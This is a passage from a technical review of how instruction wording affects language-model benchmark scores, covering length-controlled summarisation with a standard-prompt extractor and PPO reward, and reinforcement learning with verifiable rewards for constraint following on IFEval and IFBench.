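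Each training batch contained one example with its original instruction and several copies with paraphrases. The loss had two parts:

loss = imitation loss + 0.8 × divergence

The imitation loss is the usual one from supervised fine-tuning. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities under a paraphrase and under the original instruction, computed at each token of the answer. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. For example, if the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1 under the original instruction, but 0.6 and 0.4 under the paraphrase, the divergence is about 0.23 or 0.31 (using natural logarithms), depending on which set comes first in the formula.

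A model could avoid the penalty by giving the same wrong answer to every wording. The imitation loss discourages this because it still depends on the desired answer.

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Sun and colleagues trained versions without the soft prompt, without the penalty, or without either. When they left out the soft prompt, they updated all the model's parameters. The table shows accuracy on BIG-bench Lite with the students' instructions.

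| Further training | Flan-T5, 3 billion | Alpaca, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 42.9 |
| All parameters, on paraphrases | 42.3 | 42.1 |
| All parameters, on paraphrases with penalty | 43.1 | 42.8 |
| Soft prompt, on paraphrases | 52.1 | 43.0 |
| Soft prompt, on paraphrases with penalty | 53.7 | 46.6 |

The full method raised the scores by 1.8 and 3.7 points. On MMLU, the gains with new instructions were 0.4 and 2.1 points. These gains are modest, but the gap the method had to close was also small. On BIG-bench Lite, the difference between seen and new instructions shrank from 4.2 to 2.2 points for Flan-T5 and from 4.7 to 1.3 for Alpaca. The gap narrowed because the models did better with new instructions, while their scores with seen ones hardly changed.

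Training on paraphrases alone had almost no effect when only a soft prompt was tuned, and it hurt performance when the whole model was tuned, with Flan-T5 losing more than nine points. This is a reason to be cautious about fine-tuning a model on a small set of extra examples, but it is weak evidence against paraphrase augmentation in general, since 1,000 examples are very few compared with the millions in Flan-T5's original training.

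The distance measurements only partly support the idea behind the method. After training, new and seen instructions were closer together in three of the four groups, and in the yes-or-no tasks the distance shrank the most and accuracy rose the most, by 4.2 points. In question answering, the distance grew slightly while accuracy rose by 0.4 points.

### How scoring can exaggerate the effect

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) still cites Sun and colleagues for the claim that instruction-tuned models do consistently worse with valid but unfamiliar phrasings. Their comparison is difficult to repeat with the leading commercial models because the developers do not publish the tuning data, so outside researchers cannot tell which instructions a model has already seen. Later studies instead compare a benchmark's published wording with rewordings of it.

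The largest early study, *State of What Art?* (2024) by Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, tested 20 models on 39 tasks. The researchers had GPT-3.5-Turbo write instructions for 25 of the tasks, then removed the faulty ones by hand and kept roughly 200 per task. For the other 14, the same BIG-bench Lite tasks, they reused the students' instructions from 2023. Performance differed greatly between instructions with the same meaning. On a task about words that sound alike, GPT-3.5-Turbo was the best of four OpenAI models with one instruction and the worst with another.

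Some of this variation comes from the scoring. Mizrahi and colleagues counted a BIG-bench answer as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly. If a reworded instruction leads the model to write "The answer is B" instead of "B", exact matching can count the answer as wrong even though the model chose the right option. Scoring by the probability of each listed answer has a similar weakness, because a model may give more probability to an equivalent answer that is not listed.

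Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, measured how much the scoring method affects a model's apparent sensitivity to prompt wording. They ran seven models with 12 templates per benchmark and scored the answers twice, once by the usual rules and once with another language model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the usual rules. The standard deviation was 28 points under those rules and half a point with the judge.

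The templates changed the wording and also the answer format, for instance from letters to numbers, which is an especially hard test for rules that look for a fixed answer. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, a more careful program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's. The problem is therefore crude rules rather than automatic scoring in general.

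The wording of the answer options also affects scores. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scored each option of a multiple-choice question by its most probable paraphrase. This narrowed the gap between the English and Spanish scores of open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters.

These findings weaken the 2023 result without refuting it. Sun and colleagues chose among permitted answers by probability, and they report that exact matching gave the same accuracy in most cases. Both methods can miss an equivalent answer. Using a judge might have changed the collapse on Vitamin C, but nobody has rescored those answers.

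Individual answers can change with the wording even when the average is stable. Hua and colleagues had people grade the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the answer was right with some templates and wrong with others. The gains and losses largely cancelled out in the average, but a user who asks one of those questions once could still get a wrong answer because of the wording.

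### Reworded benchmark questions

More recent studies have reworded the questions themselves rather than the instruction. This adds memorisation as a possible explanation for a lower score. Benchmark questions circulate on the web, so a model's pretraining data may include the original text and its answer. A paraphrase could lower the score because it doesn't match the memorised text, even if the model understands both versions equally well.

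Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, using the original questions and five paraphrases of each written by GPT-4o mini. On MMLU, 28 models scored lower on the paraphrases than on the original questions, five scored about the same and one improved. On average across the benchmarks, a model's answer varied among the six versions for 15% to 30% of the questions.

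Lunardi and colleagues did not check the paraphrases by hand, and two of their instructions to GPT-4o mini could have changed the meaning of some questions. They asked it to avoid negations, although many exam questions contain one, as in "Which option is not true?" They also asked it to complete sentence fragments, which could change the task in HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model chooses the best continuation of a text. Some of the changed answers may therefore be correct for the reworded questions.

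Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested 23 models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on test items reworded in two ways. A language model wrote one version of each item by replacing words with synonyms, and another by keeping the words and changing the grammar, for instance from active to passive. On MMLU, synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.7 points, and grammatical changes lowered it by 1.6.

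The larger figure is a doubtful measure of the paraphrase gap. In one of their examples, about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct option changed from "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory, to "Ladder of necessities". They had instructed the synonym model to leave technical terms unchanged, but it did not always do so. The grammatical changes are a cleaner test because they leave the terms intact. GPT-5-mini lost 9.3 points with synonyms and only 1.8 with grammatical changes.

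The same problem may explain why larger models lost more on MMLU. Removing the name of the theory hurts a model that could use it to answer, but not one that was already guessing. Larger models tended to lose less on the other two benchmarks, which involved finding answers in a passage and responding to medical cases.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested several models, including two commercial ones from 2025. They had GPT-4o paraphrase each of six multiple-choice benchmarks in three ways and recorded the largest fall in score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.4 points on average, and six open models lost between 0 and 1.2. GPT-5 lost 5.7, though it ran with its reasoning set to the minimum and might do better with more. Typing errors and changes in spacing lowered scores further, by between 6 and 10 points for every model.

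An ordinary paraphrase lowers most of these models' scores by about a point, less than the falls in 2023. Romanou and colleagues caution that a language model's paraphrases may be easier to read than people's because they standardise the language. The wordings students supplied in 2023 varied more naturally. These benchmarks also test whether an answer is correct, not whether it meets a constraint, so scores could still fall further when someone rewords a word limit.

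### Lower scores and changed rankings

A fall in the average score and a change in the ranking of models are separate effects. If every model scores five points lower on instructions written by other people, the original benchmark overstates how good they all are, but their ranking stays the same. If one model gains two points and another loses two, the average is unchanged, but which of them does better may depend on the wording.

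When models differ widely in strength, their ranking is fairly stable under paraphrasing. Lunardi and colleagues compared the rankings before and after paraphrasing with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. It was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. Kostić and colleagues found a tau of 0.98 on MMLU with synonyms, even though the synonyms lowered the models' scores by 7.7 points. Their 23 models form 253 pairs, so a tau of 0.98 means that only about three pairs switched order. When the grammar was changed, tau was 0.87 for both passages and medical cases, which means that about 16 pairs switched.

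Other results look much less stable. Romanou and colleagues found that a single alteration changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. The alterations included typing errors and stray quotation marks as well as paraphrases, and a case counted even if only two nearly equal models swapped places. By contrast, the models Lunardi and colleagues tested ranged from 24% to 87% in average accuracy, so a change of a few points would not reorder most pairs.

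Mizrahi and colleagues measured agreement across many instructions at once, also on a scale from 0 to 1, and found values from 0.32 to 0.91 on the 14 tasks with the students' instructions. Scoring probably contributed to the low values. When Hua and colleagues compared four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between rankings from different templates was 0.30 under the usual scoring rules and 0.92 with the judge. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Even with better scoring, the choice of template could decide which of those four models came first.

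## Length control by translating requests into a standard form

A program can count the tokens in a summary, but it also needs the limit to check whether the summary complies. Users state limits in many ways, such as "no longer than 100 tokens", "within 100 tokens" or "I need a summary of length less than 100". In *Prompt-Based Length Controlled Generation with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Jie, Meng and colleagues translated each request into a fixed phrase, such as "less than 100 tokens". A simple rule can then check the summary's length against that phrase. They published an expanded version as *Prompt-Based Length Controlled Generation with Multiple Control Types* (2024).

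The researchers trained versions of GPT-2, which was already an old model. Their method is still worth following step by step because it separates working out which length limit the user means from writing a text that meets it, while most systems use one model for both.

### Templates and the extractor

The fixed phrase is a standard control prompt, which has five types. Four set a length limit ("more than", "less than", "equal to" and "between"), and the fifth, "none", covers requests without one. For each type, Jie and colleagues wrote about 20 templates with blanks for the article and the numbers. To make a request, they picked a type and a template, then filled the blanks with a news article and random targets between 50 and 150 tokens.

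The extractor that does the translation is a fine-tuned version of BERT, a small language model better suited to classifying text than writing it. It reads the whole request, including the article, and outputs a minimum and maximum length. These two numbers identify the type of limit. For example, a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 100 means "less than 100".

When Jie and colleagues trained the BERT extractor on 70% of the templates and tested it on the rest, it was right 99.9% of the time, the same as on familiar templates. A small GPT-2 model that wrote out the standard control prompt reached 97.5% on new templates. However, the scoring they describe for the extractor counts every request without a limit as correct, whatever the output. The 99.9% therefore does not show whether the extractor would invent a limit for such a request, for instance because an article mentions 100 protesters.

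The translation also removes some distinctions. The templates "with about ? tokens" and "with around ? tokens" both count as "equal to", so a request for about 100 tokens becomes a request for exactly 100. A user who wrote "about" would probably accept 103 tokens, but under the rule that length is an error of 3 tokens.

### The reward for each type of limit

Once the limit is in standard form, the reward can be calculated in one line of arithmetic. In the table, L is the summary's length in tokens. The last two columns give the rewards for summaries of 112 and 75 tokens.

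| Standard control prompt | Reward | L = 112 | L = 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| more than 100 tokens | −max(0, 100 − L) | 0 | −25 |
| less than 100 tokens | −max(0, L − 100) | −12 | 0 |
| equal to 100 tokens | −\|100 − L\| | −12 | −25 |
| between 80 and 100 tokens | −(max(0, 80 − L) + max(0, L − 100)) | −12 | −5 |

When the request is for between 80 and 100 tokens, a summary of 112 tokens meets the minimum, so the first part of the formula is 0. It is 12 tokens over the maximum, so the second part is 12 and the reward is −12. Any length from 80 to 100 earns 0, the highest possible reward.

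The formula for "less than 100" also gives 0 to a summary of exactly 100 tokens, so in practice it means "at most 100". Putting "no longer than" and "less than" in the same category, as the extractor does, is therefore harmless.

Because the reward falls by one for each token outside the requested length, a model can learn from near misses. A pass-or-fail check would give summaries of 101 and 300 tokens the same score. But like IFEval's checks, the reward doesn't measure the quality of the summary, so the training needs something else to keep the summaries useful.

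### Supervised training, then PPO

Jie and colleagues first used supervised learning to fine-tune three GPT-2 models, with 124, 355 and 774 million parameters. The training data were news articles with reference summaries, in one dataset from the New York Times (NYT) and another from CNN and the Daily Mail. For each article, they chose a length limit that the reference summary already met. For example, a 90-token summary might go with a request for 80 to 100 tokens.

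They also put the standard control prompt in front of the request, so the model would first read "between 80 and 100 tokens", then a colon, then the user's wording and the article.

The next stage used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI had used for InstructGPT. The model writes a summary, and the rule calculates its reward. A second network, the critic, predicts the reward. The advantage is the actual reward minus the prediction, and it determines whether the update makes the summary more or less probable.

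Suppose the model writes the 112-token summary and the critic predicts a reward of −20. The actual reward is −12, so the advantage is +8 and the update makes the summary more probable. If the critic had predicted −5, the advantage would be −7 and the update would make the same summary less probable.

A large update based on a few summaries can damage a model, so PPO limits how far the probabilities move in each round. It divides the summary's new probability by its old one to get a ratio, and then maximises the smaller of two quantities:

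ratio × advantage

ratio, limited to between 0.8 and 1.2 × advantage

With an advantage of +8, the result rises from 8 to 9.6 as the summary's probability increases to 1.2 times its old value. The result then stays at 9.6, so raising the probability further gains nothing. With an advantage of −7, lowering the summary's probability stops helping once it reaches 0.8 times its old value.

To protect summary quality, Jie and colleagues kept the supervised loss on the reference summaries in training and added a penalty for moving far from the previous version of the model. They also stopped training if BERTScore, a measure of how similar a summary is in meaning to the reference, fell by more than one point.

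Their critic is unusual because it sees the finished summary as well as the standard control prompt. A perfect critic would predict every reward exactly, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the rewards. In practice the critic was imperfect, and it seems to have helped. For "equal to" requests on CNN/Daily Mail, the smallest model's average error was 7.4 tokens after training with the critic and 11.0 without it. On NYT the errors were nearly equal, at 12.8 and 12.9.

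In the 2023 version, Jie and colleagues also replaced the rule with language models trained to predict its scores. On the same CNN/Daily Mail task, these learned scorers reduced the error from 11.9 tokens to just over 9, while the rule reduced it to 7.4. They suggest that a learned scorer might handle unfamiliar wording better, since it could take the user's own words as input. But they trained these scorers on standard control prompts, so the experiment does not test that idea.

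### Choosing the best of eight

The rule is also useful after training. The model can generate eight summaries for each request, and the program keeps the one with the highest reward. This does not change the model, but it takes more computation. If the eight summaries differ in length, one of them is likely to be close to the limit.

The table shows the smallest model's average error on NYT, in tokens. The error is the reward without its minus sign, so a summary that meets the limit has an error of 0.

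| Type of limit | Supervised training | With PPO | With selection | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 17.6 | 10.5 | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| Equal to | 28.0 | 18.8 | 17.8 | 8.7 |
| Between | 18.6 | 10.8 | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| Less than | 10.3 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| More than | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The overall figures are somewhat higher than the averages of the four types, which Jie and colleagues report separately.

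Both PPO and selection reduced the error for every type of limit, and together they reduced it further. Selection alone had a lower overall error than PPO alone. Requests for an exact length remained the hardest to meet. Their average error was almost 9 tokens even with both methods.

Supervised training had taught the model rather little about length. Its average error was 17.6 tokens, while a model that ignored the limit and wrote summaries of the usual length would have had an error of about 22.9 tokens, the average gap between the NYT reference summaries and the randomly chosen limits. The 17.6 figure is less certain than the others, because the 2023 version gives 31.2 for the same model and setting, though its other three overall figures are identical. With the higher figure, PPO would have removed two thirds of the error instead of two fifths.

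PPO helped some models more than others. On CNN/Daily Mail, it reduced the middle-sized model's error from 21.3 to 6.6 tokens, but it reduced the largest model's error only from 6.9 to 6.6. Selection then cut the largest model's error to about 3 tokens.

The summaries stayed about as close to the references as before. The smallest model's BERTScore on NYT was 67.8 after supervised training and 67.5 with both methods. This is partly because Jie and colleagues chose model versions whose BERTScore had fallen by less than a point.

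### The test with new templates

To test whether the method worked with unfamiliar wording, Jie and colleagues trained the smallest model on a random 70% of the templates and tested it on the other 30%. The table compares its error with that of a model trained on all the templates.

| Summaries | Test templates included in training | Test templates held out |
|---|---|---|
| NYT | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 7.6 | 8.1 |

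The 2023 version reports errors of 8.9 and 9.6 on CNN/Daily Mail, a similar difference. Jie and colleagues conclude that the method generalizes strongly to new templates. This is fair for the whole system, but the results do not show that the model that writes the summaries learned to understand new wordings.

The main reason is that a standard control prompt precedes each request. If a user asks for a summary "within 100 tokens", the model's input begins with "less than 100 tokens", so the model could ignore the user's wording and still have the limit. Because the extractor was so accurate, Jie and colleagues treated the correct standard prompt as known in their experiments. The summarising model therefore never had to infer a limit from a new template alone.

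Selection also makes the model look better. The NYT error of 3.9 matches the earlier result with both PPO and selection, so the program probably chose the best of eight summaries in this test too. It makes that choice using the standard control prompt. Even a model that misread the new wording might produce one summary of suitable length among the eight.

One way to separate these effects would be to remove the standard prompt and take the model's first summary. Another would be to give the model conflicting limits, with "less than 60 tokens" in the standard prompt and "less than 120 tokens" in the user's request. The summary's length would then indicate which limit the model used.

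The extractor did have to handle new wording, so its 99.9% accuracy is better evidence of generalization. But the new templates were similar to the old ones. The same researchers wrote all the templates, which vary mostly in how they ask for a summary rather than in how they state the limit. Of the 18 templates they list for "less than", nine contain the words "less than" and six contain "smaller than". The other three use "no longer than", "shorter than" and "within". A random 30% of the list would mostly state the limit in words the extractor had already seen.

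The test also used the same range of values as the training, 50 to 150 tokens, so it does not show what would happen with a limit of 500. The four types do not cover everything people ask for. "Half as long as the original" needs a calculation, and "a short paragraph" has no number. People are also more likely to count words than tokens.

The extractor is still useful. A user who gets a summary of the right length does not care which part of the system interpreted the request. A small model that only extracts length limits is also easier to test than a large one that does everything, and when it makes a mistake, a developer can see the wrong number. However, the system can only follow limits that its standard forms can express.

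### Control tokens

An earlier paper, *CTRL* (2019), describes a language model trained on texts that each began with a label called a control code. The model learned to predict each token from the code and the preceding text, so a user could influence the output by choosing a different code.

In *Controllable Abstractive Summarization* (2017), Fan, Grangier and Auli applied the same principle to length. They divided the reference summaries into groups by length, with roughly the same number of training documents in each, and gave each group its own token. During training, they put the token for the reference summary's group before the article. After training, a user could request a short summary by putting the token for a group of short summaries before the article.

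This avoids the problem of paraphrase because there is only one way to ask for each length. However, someone has to know the tokens and choose one, and each token stands for a range of lengths rather than a particular number.

Jie and colleagues' standard control prompt works much like one of these tokens. It consists of ordinary words and can contain any number in the training range, but it is still a fixed label placed before the text. They added the extractor, which derives the label from the user's own words, and a reward for output that matches the label.

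### Training for length since 2025

More recent models usually receive the user's words without a separate step that translates them into a standard form. *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 26 of these models followed length requests. It combined 360 tasks in English and Chinese with ten lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words or characters, and three types of limit: "equal to", "at most" and "at least".

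Exact lengths were again the hardest. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, missing the requested length by 13% on average, while GPT-4o missed it by 31%. The benchmark also gives a score from 0 to 100. For an exact length, a text that is 10% too long scores 82, and one that is 10% too short scores 61. o3-mini scored 75.4 for "equal to" and 99.5 for "at most". Most models scored above 90 for "at most", which is easier because any short answer satisfies it.

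The benchmark's results suggest that models lose track of how much they have written. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, tried to correct this with a combination of reinforcement learning and practice in counting. They trained four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 8,732 requests for lengths between 10 and 4,000 words. Their reward is:

max(0, 1 − |actual length − requested length| ÷ requested length)

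An answer that misses a 100-word request by 12 words gets a reward of 0.88, and one that misses a 1,000-word request by 12 words gets 0.988. The rule that Jie and colleagues used would give both −12. Dividing the error by the requested length makes more sense when the lengths vary so widely. The training also uses no critic, and instead compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same request.

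The model practices counting the words in its own answers. After the model writes an answer, the program adds a question about how many words the answer contains and trains the model to give the right number. The table shows the average percentage deviation from the requested length on LIFEBench.

| Model | Before training | Supervised | Reinforcement learning | With counting practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
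| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0 | 60.1 | 17.2 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.1 | 45.0 | 19.7 | 12.7 |

Supervised training on the same requests made both models less accurate. The researchers suggest that long answers dominated the loss, and that a model trained only on correct examples does not learn where the limit lies. Reinforcement learning roughly halved the original error. Training only on counting left output lengths almost unchanged, but it helped when reinforcement learning followed.

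Training a model to control length can weaken its other skills. After reinforcement learning on length alone, Llama-3.1-8B's IFEval score fell from 85.9 to 73.4. With counting practice, it fell only to 81.4. But the smallest Qwen model's score rose by about a point after the same reinforcement learning.

Other methods change the reward or give the model outside help. The overview *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes LCPO, a method that teaches a model to keep to a length budget stated in the prompt by combining a reward for correct answers with a length penalty. In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026), an external counter gives the model the length of its output at the end of sentences, and fine-tuning teaches the model to use this information. The counter interrupts generation, which could slow down a system that serves many users at once.

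### How well recent models keep to a length

Many strong models exceed an upper length limit when the task encourages a long answer. In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to write military planning briefs based on packets of ten to twelve documents. They listed twelve topics to cover and told the models to be thorough, but they also set a limit of 3,000 words and warned that any text beyond it would be discarded before grading. The table shows some of the results.

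| Model | Briefs over 3,000 words | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 50 | 2,333 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 50 | 2,090 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 30 | 2,034 |
| Grok 4.6 | 25 of 30 | 3,341 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27 of 30 | 3,654 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 of 30 | 5,239 |

Seven of the 20 models never exceeded the limit, including GPT-6 Astra, even though it wrote 7,084 words on average without one. Claude Opus 5 is a stronger model than Claude Sonnet 5 and produced better briefs, but it usually exceeded the limit. Gemini 3.8 Flash exceeded it every time, whether its reasoning effort was low, medium or high. Different ways of counting words might explain a few small overruns, but not an average of more than 5,000 words.

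Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used one wording of the limit throughout. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) varied the wording while keeping the limit the same. They gave models 100 short questions and asked for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. The table shows how often eleven models, including GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched off and Claude Opus 4.8, gave the right number of words. N stands for the number of words requested.

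| Wording of the constraint | Correct length (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5 |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1 |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9 |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9 |
| Use no word count except N. | 18.7 |

The last result comes from a second experiment, in which the first wording scored 49.2%, so the difference between these two is 30.5 points.

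Several of these sentences are awkward, and few people would write "Use no word count except eight." But results also varied between more natural wordings. In a comparison of nine models, "Answer using exactly N words" succeeded 54.9% of the time, and "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" only 36.7%. Neither wording is negative, so negative wording is not the whole explanation. When the constraint was to answer in strict JSON, telling models to avoid other formats improved the results from 13.1% to 20.6%.

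People misunderstanding the wordings cannot explain the differences either. All five people who read them agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" required exactly N words, but the models met the requirement 12.2 points less often with that wording than with the plain one.

Many failures were small. With the plain wording, the average error was 0.7 words, so a typical failure was an answer of seven or nine words instead of eight. A looser constraint reduced the effect of wording but did not remove it. For answers of 8 to 12 words, six models succeeded 89.4% of the time with the plain wording and 80.6% with a version that began with "avoid".

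These differences are much larger than the gap of 0.2 to 0.5 tokens that Jie and colleagues found between familiar and new templates. The two studies measure different things, but the comparison supports the view that the standard control prompt accounted for much of the consistency across templates in Jie and colleagues' 2024 study. Zhan and colleagues' models had to interpret each wording themselves.

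An extractor could turn all the wordings in the table into "Answer using exactly eight words" before the models saw them. If it did so without errors, the differences between wordings would disappear, but the models would still get the length wrong about half the time.

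## Rewarding models for constraints a program can check

Jie and colleagues' reward covered only limits on length. Programs can check many other conditions, and each check can supply a reward in the same way. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents the training of a family of open models, named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

InstructGPT's training used a second model to compute the reward. RLVR replaces that model with a program that returns pass or fail. For mathematics problems, the program compares the final answer with the known answer, and for constraints it runs a check like those in IFEval.

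The Tülu 3 developers added RLVR as the last stage, after supervised fine-tuning and training on preferences, and used PPO for the updates. Constraint following improved only slightly, with the 8-billion-parameter model's IFEval score rising from 81.1% to 82.4%. In 2025, Pyatkin and colleagues obtained much larger gains with training data built specifically to teach constraint following.

### From constraints to a reward

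Pyatkin and colleagues made each training prompt by attaching between one and six constraints to a request from Tülu 3's public fine-tuning data. They drew the constraints from the 25 types in IFEval and from IFTrain, 29 new types that they wrote. They used a list of conflicts to keep contradictory constraints out of the same prompt. Most of their experiments used between 60,000 and 100,000 prompts.

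The model being trained writes 16 answers to each prompt, and a separate program checks each constraint. The reward for an answer is the sum of the results. The formula also includes a weight and a multiplier for each constraint, but if these are all 1, the reward is the number of constraints the answer satisfies.

The update uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). PPO needs a critic to predict the reward, while GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group. Ren, He and colleagues (2026), in *SEIF*, give the formula:

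advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a prompt asks for a summary of at most 100 words that includes "harbour" twice and has no commas. The table shows four possible answers.

| Answer | At most 100 words | "Harbour" twice | No commas | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 | +1.41 |
| B | Yes | Yes | No | 2 | 0 |
| C | Yes | No | Yes | 2 | 0 |
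| D | Yes | No | No | 1 | −1.41 |

The average reward is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.71. The update makes answer A more probable and answer D less probable, within limits like those in PPO. Answers B and C received the average reward, so their rewards have no effect.

Some developers reward an answer only if it satisfies every constraint. *Rufus-Air*, a training recipe from Amazon, uses this rule (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). In the example, the rewards would then be 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages would be +1.73 for answer A and −0.58 for each of the others. The model would no longer get credit for partial success, but it could not get a reward by skipping the hardest constraint.

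If all the answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This happens when a prompt is too easy or too hard, so Chang and colleagues removed prompts that their model already passed in more than 80% of eight attempts, and prompts that a separate teacher model failed four times in a row.

### IFBench and the main result

To find constraints for IFBench that were not already in IFEval, Pyatkin and colleagues collected ideas from people who use language models, added others that cover basic skills, and kept those that a short program could check. One of the 58 constraints requires every word to have a prime number of letters. Another requires each sentence to be longer than the one before by a fixed number of words.

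Most of the 300 prompts combine one or two constraints with a real user's request from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The requests came from an unreleased part of WildChat, so models were unlikely to have seen them in training. People checked that each constraint made sense with its request.

Training raised the Tülu 3 model's IFEval score by about 11 points, from 81.1% to 92.2%, and its IFBench score by about 19 points, from 25.5% to 44.6%. The final IFBench score is from the paper's tables; its introduction gives 45.9%. The training started from the version of the model before Tülu 3's own RLVR stage, but the paper compares its results with the released Tülu 3 model, which scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench.

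The model improved most on constraints about individual words, where its score rose from 7.0% to 48.1%. Its score rose from 13.3% to 36.7% on constraints about sentences, and only from 45.3% to 53.1% on constraints about counting.

Not all of this is transfer to new constraints. The published lists of training and test constraints overlap, although Pyatkin and colleagues describe the two sets as separate. Both lists include an identically worded constraint to put a keyword at a given position in a given sentence. Other constraints are similar. IFTrain includes a constraint to write one palindrome, and IFBench includes one to write at least ten. Both also include a constraint to copy part of the request, with positions counted in characters in IFTrain and in words in IFBench. The paper does not report a score without these constraints.

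### What the training data should contain

Pyatkin and colleagues varied the training data and method to find out what produced the gains.

Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt gave better results than training with up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two. One possible reason is that harder prompts produce more variation in the rewards, which GRPO needs.

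**Variety of constraints.** The researchers combined all of IFTrain with between 5 and 25 of the IFEval constraints. IFEval scores were highest with all 25, while IFBench scores depended much less on the number. In another experiment, they removed one category of constraint at a time. IFEval scores fell most when they removed the length or keyword constraints, and barely changed when they removed those on capital letters or format. A model can apparently do well on some kinds of constraint without training on them.

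**Range of values.** A model trained on one range of values did worse on a separate range, as with the sentence limits described earlier. Training on a wider range that included the test range worked about as well as training on the test range itself, and often better. A developer who doesn't know which limits users will ask for can therefore train on a wide range with little or no loss in performance. The experiment measured this only on IFEval, with constraint types that were in the training data.

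**Single-turn and multi-turn data.** In single-turn data, the user gives the request and its constraints together. In multi-turn data, a request and an answer come first, and the user then asks for a rewrite that satisfies a constraint. The table shows the scores of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training on each type of data.

| Training data | IFEval, single-turn | IFBench, single-turn | IFEval, multi-turn | IFBench, multi-turn |
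|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 89.1 | 45.9 | 85.2 | 71.7 |
| Multi-turn | 81.5 | 34.7 | 90.2 | 68.6 |
| Both | 86.6 | 54.8 | 89.5 | 72.9 |

Training only on rewrites lowered both single-turn scores by 8 to 11 points compared with single-turn training. Pyatkin and colleagues write that training only on rewrites mostly improved multi-turn results on IFBench, but it lowered this model's multi-turn results by about 3 points. The mixture gave the best IFBench scores in both the single-turn and multi-turn settings.

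**GRPO and preference training.** The same programs can also produce data for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Pyatkin and colleagues built pairs from the answers of five other models. In each pair, the preferred answer satisfied every constraint and the rejected answer broke at least one. They then trained with DPO and GRPO on the same prompts.

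| Starting model | Training method | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | DPO | 76.9 | 25.2 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | GRPO | 85.8 | 28.6 |
| After preference training | DPO | 79.7 | 29.3 |
| After preference training | GRPO | 89.7 | 30.6 |

GRPO did better in every comparison, but its advantage was 9 to 10 points on IFEval and only 1 to 3 on IFBench. The smallest difference, 1.3 points, is about four of the 300 IFBench prompts. The experiment shows that GRPO is better at teaching familiar constraints, but it remains uncertain whether GRPO also transfers better to new ones.

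Part of the difference may come from the preference data, which had few fully correct answers to hard prompts. The five models satisfied all the constraints in only 6% to 26% of their answers. More than half of these fully correct answers were to prompts with one constraint, and only 2% were to prompts with five. GRPO can learn from harder prompts because it does not need a fully correct answer. With summed rewards, an answer that satisfies three of five constraints can still be the best in its group.

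Base models trained to write out their reasoning before answering also did well on IFBench. Llama 3.1 reached 54.1% and Qwen2.5 reached 53.7%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through other training, reached 45.9% when trained on single-turn data. The base models also had a limit of 10,240 tokens per answer, up from 2,048, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. They were poor general assistants after this training. The Qwen2.5 base model scored only 15.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

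### What a high IFBench score means in 2026

In mid-2025, most leading models scored below 50% on IFBench. In November 2026, Grok 4.3 had the top score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a public leaderboard, with 83.3%. Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 followed with 82.9% each.

Models may have become better at following unfamiliar constraints in general, or developers may have trained them on constraints like those in IFBench, and the scores alone don't show which. The IFBench constraints and their checking programs have been public since 2025, and IFTrain gives developers a set of similar constraints to train on.

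Chang and colleagues used IFBench to test three models that all started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base. The official release of GLM-4.5-Air scored 33.6%, INTELLECT-3 scored 29.3% and their own Rufus-Air scored 76.9%. Because the base model was the same, the difference must come from later training.

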